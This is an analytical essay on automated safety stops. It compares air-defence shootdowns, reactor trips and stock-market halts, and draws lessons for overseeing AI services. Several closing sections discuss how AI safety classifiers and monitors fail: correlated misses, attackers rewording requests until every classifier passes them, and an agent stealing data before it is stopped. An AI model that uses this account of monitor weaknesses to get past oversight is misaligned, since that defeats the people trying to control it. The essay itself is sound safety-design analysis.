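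Hawley has been giving the same warning for 25 years, so he has some interest in finding that events proved him right, but one of the Army's own lead investigators told him that his 1992 paper had predicted everything that went wrong in 2003. His diagnosis also suggests that the Defense Science Board's remedy of giving operators more control is incomplete, because it helps only if they know when to use that control. By 2017, Hawley still considered Patriot training too short for such a complex job. The Army had begun teaching crews to question the computer's classifications, but similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

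Hawley would keep the automatic mode, because an operator who checks every missile will let some through when dozens arrive together.

*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) emphasises how the military buys and develops software more than how crews use it, and applies this explanation to Patriot and the Vincennes. The two accounts overlap, since poor design choices gave the crews so little information. But they suggest different remedies, because better training wouldn't have narrowed the missile criteria or made the Tornado's cockpit show the fault.

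### The airliner that seemed to descend

On 3 July 1988, USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both civilian and military aircraft. Seven minutes later, the ship shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship had Aegis, a radar and weapons system then almost untested in battle. Its recordings show that the airliner climbed steadily throughout. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that the sensor data were accurate. But in roughly the last half minute, a crew member repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, as if it were attacking.

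The error began soon after the airliner took off, when an operator picked up a military IFF code that Iranian F-14 fighters were known to use. The signal probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The operator's equipment was pointed at the airfield and didn't automatically follow the airliner as it flew away. He received the code only once or twice, while the ship's main radar system showed only a civilian code. But he announced an F-14, and the crew entered the airliner into the system as one.

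One officer suggested the aircraft might be a commercial flight. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor checked the published timetable and found no match, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late, and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones.

The time left for correcting the mistake ran out quickly.

| Time before the decision to fire | Event |
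|---|---|
| 7 minutes 5 seconds | The ship first detects Flight 655 |
| About 4 minutes | Captain Will Rogers learns of a possible threat |
| Less than 1 minute | The aircraft comes within about ten miles, and Rogers has to choose |
| 20 to 30 seconds | A crew member first reports that it is descending |

### Stress and expectation

The investigators couldn't reconcile the crew's memories with the recordings, so they called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist. The two experts suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people under stress perceive what they expect and reject data that don't fit.

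The crew had several reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of one around the Fourth of July holiday, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. An Iranian patrol plane was flying where it could have guided an attacker. The ship was also in a gun battle, with one gun jammed, and was turning so sharply at high speed that it heeled over.

Once the crew had labelled the aircraft an F-14, they could interpret almost anything it did as consistent with that label. It didn't answer their radio warnings, which would be expected of an attacker but also of an airline pilot who wasn't monitoring the emergency frequency. It kept coming towards the ship because the ship lay near its route. The petty officer reported that it was descending, although his own display must have shown its altitude rising. He feared that the gunboats would distract his superiors, so he repeated his warnings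 whenever the voice circuit was free and was shouting by the end.

The error then passed up the chain of command without anyone checking it. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats had the same information on his console but didn't look. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he relied on people he had worked with and trusted. Rogers relied on him because his own attention was on the gunboats. Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but investigators couldn't establish that they had reached that view independently, so their agreement can't be treated as separate confirmation.

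Aegis showed altitude as a number on small displays, and the large screens in front of the captain didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Someone had to work that out by comparing successive numbers in the middle of a battle, which made the correct reading harder to find. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended studying a way to put that information on the large screen.

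### Whether the right altitude would have saved the flight

Senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who headed US forces in the region, thought the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs thought it unlikely that the report determined the decision to fire, because the aircraft, about 13,000 feet up and nine miles away, could still have attacked. He also argued that the mistaken F-14 label wasn't critical, because without it the crew would still have treated the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile".

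That argument partly excuses the crew but makes the procedure look worse. Regional guidance told ships to treat every track from Iran as an assumed enemy. This amounts to a classifier that flags all traffic from one airfield and leaves people a few minutes to clear the harmless flights. Crist ordered a correction to the guidance. The airliner also had few ways to show it was harmless, since the Chairman discounted even its civilian code and its position in an air corridor. He reasoned that an attacker could use both as a disguise.

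Rogers had shown some restraint. He had permission to fire at 20 miles, and one of his officers asked him to, but he waited because he lacked confirming electronic evidence. As the aircraft came closer, he could no longer wait. Both reviewers concluded that he had acted reasonably on what his crew told him. The Chairman assigned the main responsibility to Iran for starting the gunboat fight and letting an airliner fly into it. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reported this verdict. American officers were judging an American ship, but the same investigation also produced the evidence that undermines the crew's account.

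### Where the person stood in each case

In the Patriot cases, people accepted a computer's wrong classification, while the Vincennes crew overlooked a correct measurement. But all three shootdowns required human action.

| | What the machine provided | What people did | If nobody had acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | A wrong classification | Accepted it and fired | No shot, by the British account |
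| F/A-18 | A missile track with no missile | Readied the launchers without meaning to fire | No shot |
| Flight 655 | Accurate altitude, but no aircraft type | Misread the altitude and fired | No shot |

In this sense, each case had a human in the loop. In Patriot's automatic mode, the person is on the loop instead and can veto an engagement until the missile hits. Halting first and reviewing later has no direct equivalent in air defence, because a shootdown can't be undone. The closest option is to hold fire and gather more information, which might have saved the Tornado. But if the target had been a missile, the battery's crew could have died while waiting.

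US policy doesn't require a person to approve every shot. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A human on the loop, who supervises the weapon and can intervene, can satisfy this. The directive also exempts some supervised systems from the senior review it requires for other autonomous weapons. The exemption covers the defence of bases and ships against very fast or very numerous attacks, which is the purpose of Patriot's automatic mode and Aegis.

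"Appropriate" can be interpreted in many ways. According to Hawley, air and missile defences had been under a similar requirement for "positive human control" for about 20 years, and nobody had clearly defined it. In his experience, developers claimed to have met it whenever there was a person at the console. All three shootdowns met that standard. A more useful requirement would specify what the person must be able to see, how long they have to respond and what happens if they do nothing.

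Newer international texts put more emphasis on people's ability to judge. A declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls for training people to understand a system's limits and to resist automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants.

### An experiment with 9,000 people

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily people change their minds on a machine's advice. They asked about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with ten or seven seconds for each. An adviser then offered an opinion, and the participant could change their answer.

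Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been thoroughly tested or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right. Some rounds had no advice. Participants switched their answers 23% of the time when they had the chance. With AI advice, the predicted rate was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those who knew a little more, and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

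These participants often had good reason to switch, though, because they could barely do the task themselves. In practice rounds, without time pressure, they got an average of 2.65 out of five right, when guessing would have given 2.5. Participants with perfect practice scores followed AI advice less often (18%) than those who got every practice round wrong (more than 25%).

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured actual errors by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and comparing them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. As with Patriot, the rate depends on the denominator. Counting only trials with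 wrong advice, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

Cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was, switching in 8.5% of trials with a well-tested one and 4.6% with one still in testing. Their training may explain the better results, but so may two other differences. They were much better at recognising aircraft, with 77% correct in practice compared with 52% for the public, and they took part three years later, when AI was more familiar. The researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but that can't remove every difference between volunteers at a military academy and the public.

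Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which they interpret as algorithm aversion, or undue distrust of a machine. That figure is doubtful because the analysis seems to include people who were right from the start and had no reason to switch. They say they looked at cases where the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but the analysis includes 1,592 trials. With 702 people, five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there would be about 1,560 such rounds with AI advice in total, whether or not the advice contradicted the first answer.

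They cite the Vincennes as an example of the same distrust, claiming that Aegis identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The official investigation contradicts this. Aegis measured the aircraft's height, speed and course, but the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs pointed out that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify an aircraft's type, so the crew had no identification to reject. A system that displayed "climbing, probably an airliner" might have prevented the disaster, but could also have been wrong about the next aircraft.

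Neither experiment reproduces the conditions in a Patriot battery. Participants could check a picture, and their adviser was right only about half the time, whereas crews in Iraq had a symbol on a screen and a system with a record of success. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If so, improving a classifier can make the person who checks it less likely to catch its remaining errors.

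### What carries over to AI services

Patriot engagements are much rarer than flags on a large AI service. About 60 Patriot units had 11 engagements in 30 days of war, or roughly one per unit every five or six months. At Patriot's error rate per flight, a service with 10 million requests a day would still wrongly flag nearly 500 a day. Patriot operators have trouble staying alert because almost nothing happens, whereas people who review flagged chats get too many false alarms. OpenAI's most serious training alerts may be closer to the Patriot problem, especially if they become rare. Staff would then need practice with difficult false alarms as well as real ones, which Patriot crews didn't get before 2003.

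A wrong refusal is much easier to undo than a shootdown, so AI companies can often halt first and review later. An air-defence crew can cause irreversible harm either by firing wrongly or by failing to fire, whereas for an AI service usually only the failure to block is irreversible, for instance when an agent publishes stolen data. This justifies a lower threshold for blocking than for firing a missile, provided that someone does review the block afterwards. The F/A-18 case is a warning about how to design that review. If one button both acknowledges an alert and lets an agent continue, someone will eventually press it for the wrong reason.

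AI companies also usually have more than a minute to decide, and they can use that time to gather evidence. An agent's next few actions may show what it is doing, just as the Tornado's next turn would have. The delay helps only if the reviewer looks at something new. On the Vincennes, the officer advising the captain had the correct altitude on his own console but relied on a colleague's report. A second reviewer who reads the first reviewer's conclusion before the log is likely to make the same mistake.

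The lesson about narrow criteria applies less well to AI services, because attackers adapt. It made sense for the RAF board to recommend matching Patriot's criteria to Iraq's weapons, since a country can't acquire a new type of missile overnight. Someone attacking an AI service can reword a request in seconds, so criteria matched to known attacks are soon outdated. Attackers can also fake signs of innocence. US commanders gave little weight to a civilian transponder code because a fighter could send one too, and an AI company has the same reason to doubt a user who says she is a toxicologist. Hard-to-forge credentials would help her, as encrypted IFF was supposed to help the Tornado, but only if she finds out when they stop working.

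## Reactor trips and trading halts

Nuclear reactors and stock exchanges both have systems that automatically halt operations, and a halt is usually easier to reverse than a missile launch. A reactor protection system shuts down a reactor by driving neutron-absorbing rods into its core. Engineers call this a trip or a scram. A stock exchange's system suspends trading in a share whose price moves too fast. Both systems act within seconds and without human approval, much like a classifier that cuts off an AI model's answer.

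### Why two of four channels have to agree

If a reactor had only one water-level sensor, a fault in it could shut down a healthy plant or hide a real leak. Designers therefore measure the same quantity through several channels, each with its own sensor and trip signal. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11*, this prevents one failed part from stopping the reactor and lets staff test the equipment while the plant runs. The *STP 3 & 4 Final Safety Analysis Report*, written for two planned reactors in Texas, describes four separate divisions of sensors and trip logic.

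A common rule is to trip the reactor when at least two of four channels signal a trip. Suppose each channel gives a false alarm 1% of the time when nothing is wrong, misses 1% of real emergencies, and errs independently of the others.

| Rule for tripping | False trips | Missed emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | 2% | 0.01% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 2% |
| At least one in each of two pairs | 0.04% | 0.02% |
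| Any two of four | 0.06% | 0.0004% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With two channels, the designer has to choose which error to reduce, but four channels reduce both. A false trip requires two channels to be wrong at once, and there are six possible pairs, so the chance is about 6 × 0.01², or 0.06%. A miss requires three channels to fail together, and there are four possible sets of three, so the chance is about 4 × 0.01³, or 0.0004%. Moving the threshold of a single classifier reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

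The last row covers the case where technicians have taken one of the four channels out for testing. The remaining three still make both kinds of error far less often than a single channel does.

### Failures with a shared cause

All these figures depend on the channels failing independently. Suppose that one in ten of each channel's misses has a cause that disables all four, such as a batch of badly calibrated sensors. The system would then miss about 0.1% of emergencies instead of 0.0004%, or 250 times as many. Adding a fifth or sixth channel of the same kind would hardly reduce that rate.

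Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it accounts for most of the risk in real plants. Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* uses US operating records from 1984 to 1995 to estimate that one version of the system would fail to trip the reactor about once in 45,000 demands if operators did nothing. About 95% of that risk comes from common causes.

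Nearly half of the risk came from two electronic cards, one in each half of the system, that passed on the final trip signal. If both failed, the rods would not drop even if all the sensors agreed. In 1989 maintenance work disabled both cards at one plant while the reactor was shut down, and staff found the fault before restarting it. The manufacturer's card design and the plant's procedures have since changed, but the laboratory still expected this pair of cards to be the largest single source of risk.

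In its *Combustion Engineering Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* (1998), the laboratory reported a similar pattern in another manufacturer's reactors, where common causes made up about 99% of the risk. Across the industry, about 80% of common-cause events came from ordinary wear or from parts that had drifted out of specification. Staff found almost all the component failures through tests or routine inspections, and only two came to light when a reactor needed to trip.

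Wear is gradual, so regular testing can catch it. Software faults are harder to find this way, because identical programs can all fail on the same unusual input without warning. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, notes that engineers still debate how to show that a computer-based safety system has no common-cause failures.

AI classifiers resemble the software more than the sensors. Suppose a company runs four classifiers that each miss 5% of harmful requests, and blocks a request when at least two flag it. If their errors were independent, the group would miss about 0.05%. If a fifth of each classifier's misses are requests that all four miss, the group misses at least 1%, about 20 times as many. Classifiers trained on similar examples are likely to share such misses. They may also share false positives, so that all four flag a toxicologist's legitimate requests and the vote still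 blocks them.

Attackers can keep rewording a request until it gets past every classifier, so the classifiers could share a much higher proportion of their misses on real attacks than on a random test set.

A better defence is to add a detector that works differently. Reactors can trip on pressure, temperature or neutron levels as well as water level, and Anthropic combines its classifier's score with a probe's. A human operator can also serve this purpose. In the Westinghouse plants, the manual trip switch bypasses the two vulnerable cards, and assuming that operators will use it lowers the estimated risk by about 75%.

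In one of the Combustion Engineering designs, however, the manual switch reduced the estimated risk by only 13%, even though the laboratory assumed that operators would fail 1% of the time. This is probably because the switch shares some parts with the automatic system. An AI company's emergency stop has the same weakness if it runs through the software that has just failed.

### How often US reactors trip

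The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, keeps a public list of reactor scrams since 2011 and records whether each was automatic or manual. An unofficial count by NukeWorker, a website for people in the industry, lists 779 scrams, of which 464 were automatic and 315 manual. This includes 19 from part of 2026. The annual total peaked at 69 in 2013.

The 760 scrams before 2026 average about 51 a year if they cover 15 years. The NRC oversees 95 reactors, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, so a reactor scrams about once every two years on average.

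Calculating a false-positive rate would require sorting the trips behind these totals by cause and deciding which were needed. When a pump fails and the reactor trips as designed, the alarm is correct, even if the fault would never have led to an accident.

The time lost to a trip is easier to estimate. According to NukeWorker, reactors took an average of about 11 days to return to full power after a trip over the last five years. At one trip every two years, a reactor spends about six days a year recovering, or 1.6% of its time. An electricity grid can cope with this because other power stations make up the shortfall. Six days a year without full service would be very poor reliability for an AI product that a business uses every day.

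How a regulator counts stops can also affect whether people make them. According to Riti's *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (2026), the NRC's main indicator covers all unplanned scrams, automatic and manual, and every one leads to at least a follow-up inspection. Because both kinds count equally, an operator who sees a trip coming gains nothing on this indicator by waiting for the automatic trip. An older indicator, which covered scrams with a loss of normal cooling, raised concerns about unintended effects on operators' decisions. Riti wrote the paper for an industry association that wants the NRC to drop that indicator's successor, so the association has an interest in stressing such problems. Even so, an AI company that scored its teams on how few training runs they paused would give them an incentive to clear doubtful alerts.

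### The first thirty minutes

Nuclear designers commonly assume that operators will do nothing useful in the first minutes of an accident, so the automatic systems must keep the plant safe by themselves during that period. The period is often 30 minutes, though it varies by country and task. Operators may act sooner, but designers can't rely on them to do so.

A fixed time allowance lets operators work out what is wrong. In the first minutes they face many alarms at once, some caused by others, and their first explanation may be mistaken. The allowance also stops a designer from claiming on paper that a trained operator will find the right valve in 90 seconds.

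A nuclear plant's safety doesn't depend on people during the 30-minute period. OpenAI's rule for pausing model activity also uses 30 minutes, but the activity continues during that time unless people stop it.

### Three Mile Island

The convention covers operators who do nothing, but not operators who switch off a working system, as operators did at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979.

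At about four in the morning, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor tripped automatically within seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close. The light didn't show whether the valve had moved, and the operators believed it was shut.

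About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and began replacing the lost water. The reactor was still losing water, but steam forming inside it was pushing water up into the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor. The operators saw the water level in the tank rising, and they had been trained not to let it fill up. They concluded that the reactor had too much water, so they shut down one emergency pump and throttled the other.

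The leak continued for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted. A presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been minor if the staff had left the emergency cooling on. Operators at a similar plant in Ohio had made the same mistake 18 months earlier, at low power and without serious damage, but nobody had clearly warned the crew in Pennsylvania.

The reactor had already tripped when the damage began. After a trip, radioactive material in the core keeps producing heat, at first about 6% of full power, and pumps have to remove it. A plant can therefore be in danger long after the reactor stops. This is why Idaho National Laboratory's *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events* (2024) tracks how often plants lose outside power, which can make it harder to keep a reactor safely shut down.

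Letting operators start a protective action is much safer than letting them cancel one, so the accident isn't a reason to remove all human controls. Suppose an automatic system misses 1% of real emergencies and operators misjudge 10% of them, independently. If either can start the protective action, only 0.1% of emergencies go unanswered. If the operators can also cancel it, and do so whenever they misjudge, 10% go unanswered, the same as with no automatic system.

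Someone must still be able to end a false alarm. After the accident, the NRC told operators to leave emergency cooling running until their instruments showed that the water in the reactor was well below boiling. Operators could still intervene, but they first had to check a measurement closely related to the danger. An AI company could similarly require staff to confirm that an agent's network connections are closed before they clear an alert. An "agent stopped" message is not enough if it confirms only that someone sent the command.

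### A fifteen-second test before a trading halt

US stock exchanges introduced automatic halts for single shares after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. In 20 minutes that afternoon, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those just before, and the exchanges later cancelled them. The first rule stopped trading in a share for five minutes whenever its price moved 10% within five minutes. According to Moise (2023), it halted large companies' shares too often, sometimes because of a single erroneous trade.

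The exchanges began replacing single-stock circuit breakers in 2013 with a rule called limit up-limit down (LULD), which sets a band of permitted prices around a share's average price over the last five minutes. The band is usually 5% either side for large companies and 10% for most smaller ones.

Suppose a large company's share has averaged $25. Nobody may trade it below $23.75 or above $26.25. If the lowest offer to sell falls to $23.75, a 15-second "limit state" begins. Trading continues normally if buyers take all the offers at that price, or sellers withdraw them, in that time. Otherwise trading in the share stops on every market for five minutes and restarts with an auction.

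A limit state prevents trades at extreme prices without immediately halting trading, which gives the problem 15 seconds to clear up by itself. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 limit states that year and 10,763 halts, so about nine in ten limit states ended without a halt. An AI service could similarly hold an agent's irreversible actions for a few seconds while the agent continues with the rest of its task.

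It is hard to say whether the remaining halts are mistakes. Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, found that prices tended to return to the earlier band after a halt. They infer that some halts follow a temporary shortage of orders rather than real news about the company. Such a halt may have prevented sales at absurd prices or interrupted a market that would have recovered within a minute. The new rule produced fewer halts than the old one in large companies' shares and more in small ones.

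### 24 August 2015

The rule's first severe test came on a Monday morning when share prices were falling around the world. *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), a staff study by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes unusual price swings around the 9:30 opening. Staff counted 1,278 halts that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds whose own shares trade on an exchange, and 220 were in other securities. The total is about 30 times the daily average for 2025.

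Trading never halted in 80% of such products, and halted about three times on average in each of the rest. One fund of low-volatility shares halted three times between 9:30 and 9:48, with only 15 seconds of trading between halts.

Halts and late openings made it harder to price these funds. A fund that owns 500 companies' shares should cost about as much as the shares themselves. Traders normally keep the two prices together by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. They can't do this safely if some of the shares aren't trading, or if they might be unable to sell the fund a minute after buying it. Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015), in *US Equity Market Structure*, blame these interruptions for part of the disorder. They work for BlackRock, which sells such funds and so had an incentive to blame something other than the funds.

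At 9:35 a.m. on August 24, 2015, the New York Stock Exchange had opened only 38% of its companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Late openings can't explain all the price swings, because a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index also swung sharply although all its companies' shares opened on time. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that funds were most likely to halt if trading in them had surged or if the supply of waiting orders had shrunk. The quarter of funds that followed the S&P 500 most closely were 21 times as likely to halt as the quarter that followed it least closely. The exchanges had set limits for each security separately, but one shock hit hundreds of securities together, like a common-cause failure in a reactor.

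Reopening after a halt caused further trouble. The exchange NYSE Arca limited how far a price could move in the auction that ended a halt. Its reopening prices therefore varied less than those on other exchanges, but many orders went unfilled and the funds recovered more slowly, according to The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. The ICI, which represents investment funds, complained that the exchanges had no common procedure for restarting. One critic quoted in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* thought a five-minute halt was sometimes too short for the prices of the underlying shares to settle, so some securities soon halted again.

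The same morning also produced a possible miss. A separate rule halts the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%. According to an SEC staff summary reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the largest fund tracking the index fell 7.8%, but the published index fell only 5.2% because it still used Friday's prices for companies that hadn't opened yet. The rule therefore didn't trigger. That may have been lucky, since the fund was back above its opening price by 9:40, when a halt called at the bottom would still have been in force.

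### Changes since 2015

The exchanges worked mainly on how trading restarts. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* describes wider price limits in reopening auctions, automatic extensions when buy and sell orders are far out of balance, and a wait for new price bands before trading resumes. The exchanges also improved the starting point for the bands. If no trade opens the day, the system now uses the previous day's closing price instead of the midpoint between the first buy and sell offers, which could be far from a realistic price.

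| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit states | 75,217 | 97,195 |
| Halts | 8,787 | 10,763 |
| Halts as a share of limit states | 11.7% | 11.1% |
| Average halts per day | 35 | 43 |

About 65% of the 2025 halts were in smaller companies' shares priced at $3 or more. The roughly 1,300 exchange-traded products in the group with the tightest bands had fewer than one halt a day between them. The Operating Committee, made up of the exchanges and an industry regulator, concluded that the bands needed no adjustment. But the committee counts halts without judging which were necessary. Its daily figures give the median, the average and the level exceeded on one day in ten, which don't show how the rule performs on a day like 24 August.

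The exchanges proposed in 2024 to apply the tighter bands to nearly all exchange-traded products, according to Justia (2024), but the committee reports no substantive changes to the rule in 2025. The committee was then preparing bands for overnight trading, when there are usually fewer orders.

Some trading halts have been clearly false. One morning, the shared data processor for NYSE-listed shares published wrong price bands. The exchange then had to determine which halts between 9:30 and 10:27 were erroneous, according to TipRanks' *NYSE evaluating which LULD halts were erroneous for potential busts*. Every market relied on the same processor for the bands, so there was no second source to check them against.

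### When stopping is the safe choice

Stopping is a good default when the stopped system is easy to keep safe and its users can manage without it for a while. A reactor with working pumps meets both conditions if the grid has spare capacity. Trading in a single share usually does too, because most investors can wait five minutes. The halts on 24 August did more damage because traders needed one security's price to value another, and many prices became unavailable at once.

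Refusing one request or pausing one coding session is like halting trading in a single stock, while cutting off a whole AI service is closer to halting the entire market. Hospitals, software companies and security teams may all depend on the same model and would lose it at the same time. Their outage plans may also fail together, because if every customer switches to the same rival service, it may slow down or fail too.

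An abrupt stop can also leave work in a dangerous state. An agent moving a customer database may have deleted the old copy before checking the new one. If the agent is stealing the data, stopping it at once is clearly right. If the alarm is uncertain, the service could block new tasks and outside connections but let the agent finish or undo the current step. Someone may need to take over a stopped agent's work, just as a reactor still needs cooling after a trip.

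The company also has to decide beforehand how the service will restart. A fixed five-minute pause was too short for some funds in 2015, and an automatic restart would be reckless if an AI company hadn't yet found the cause of an alarm. A halt with no stated end is also a problem, because customers can't tell whether to wait or move their work elsewhere. Many AI services would be well suited to the exchanges' solution, a short halt that extends automatically under published conditions. For customers who can't safely wait, the company could keep an older model running on separate systems, so that the same fault doesn't stop both models.
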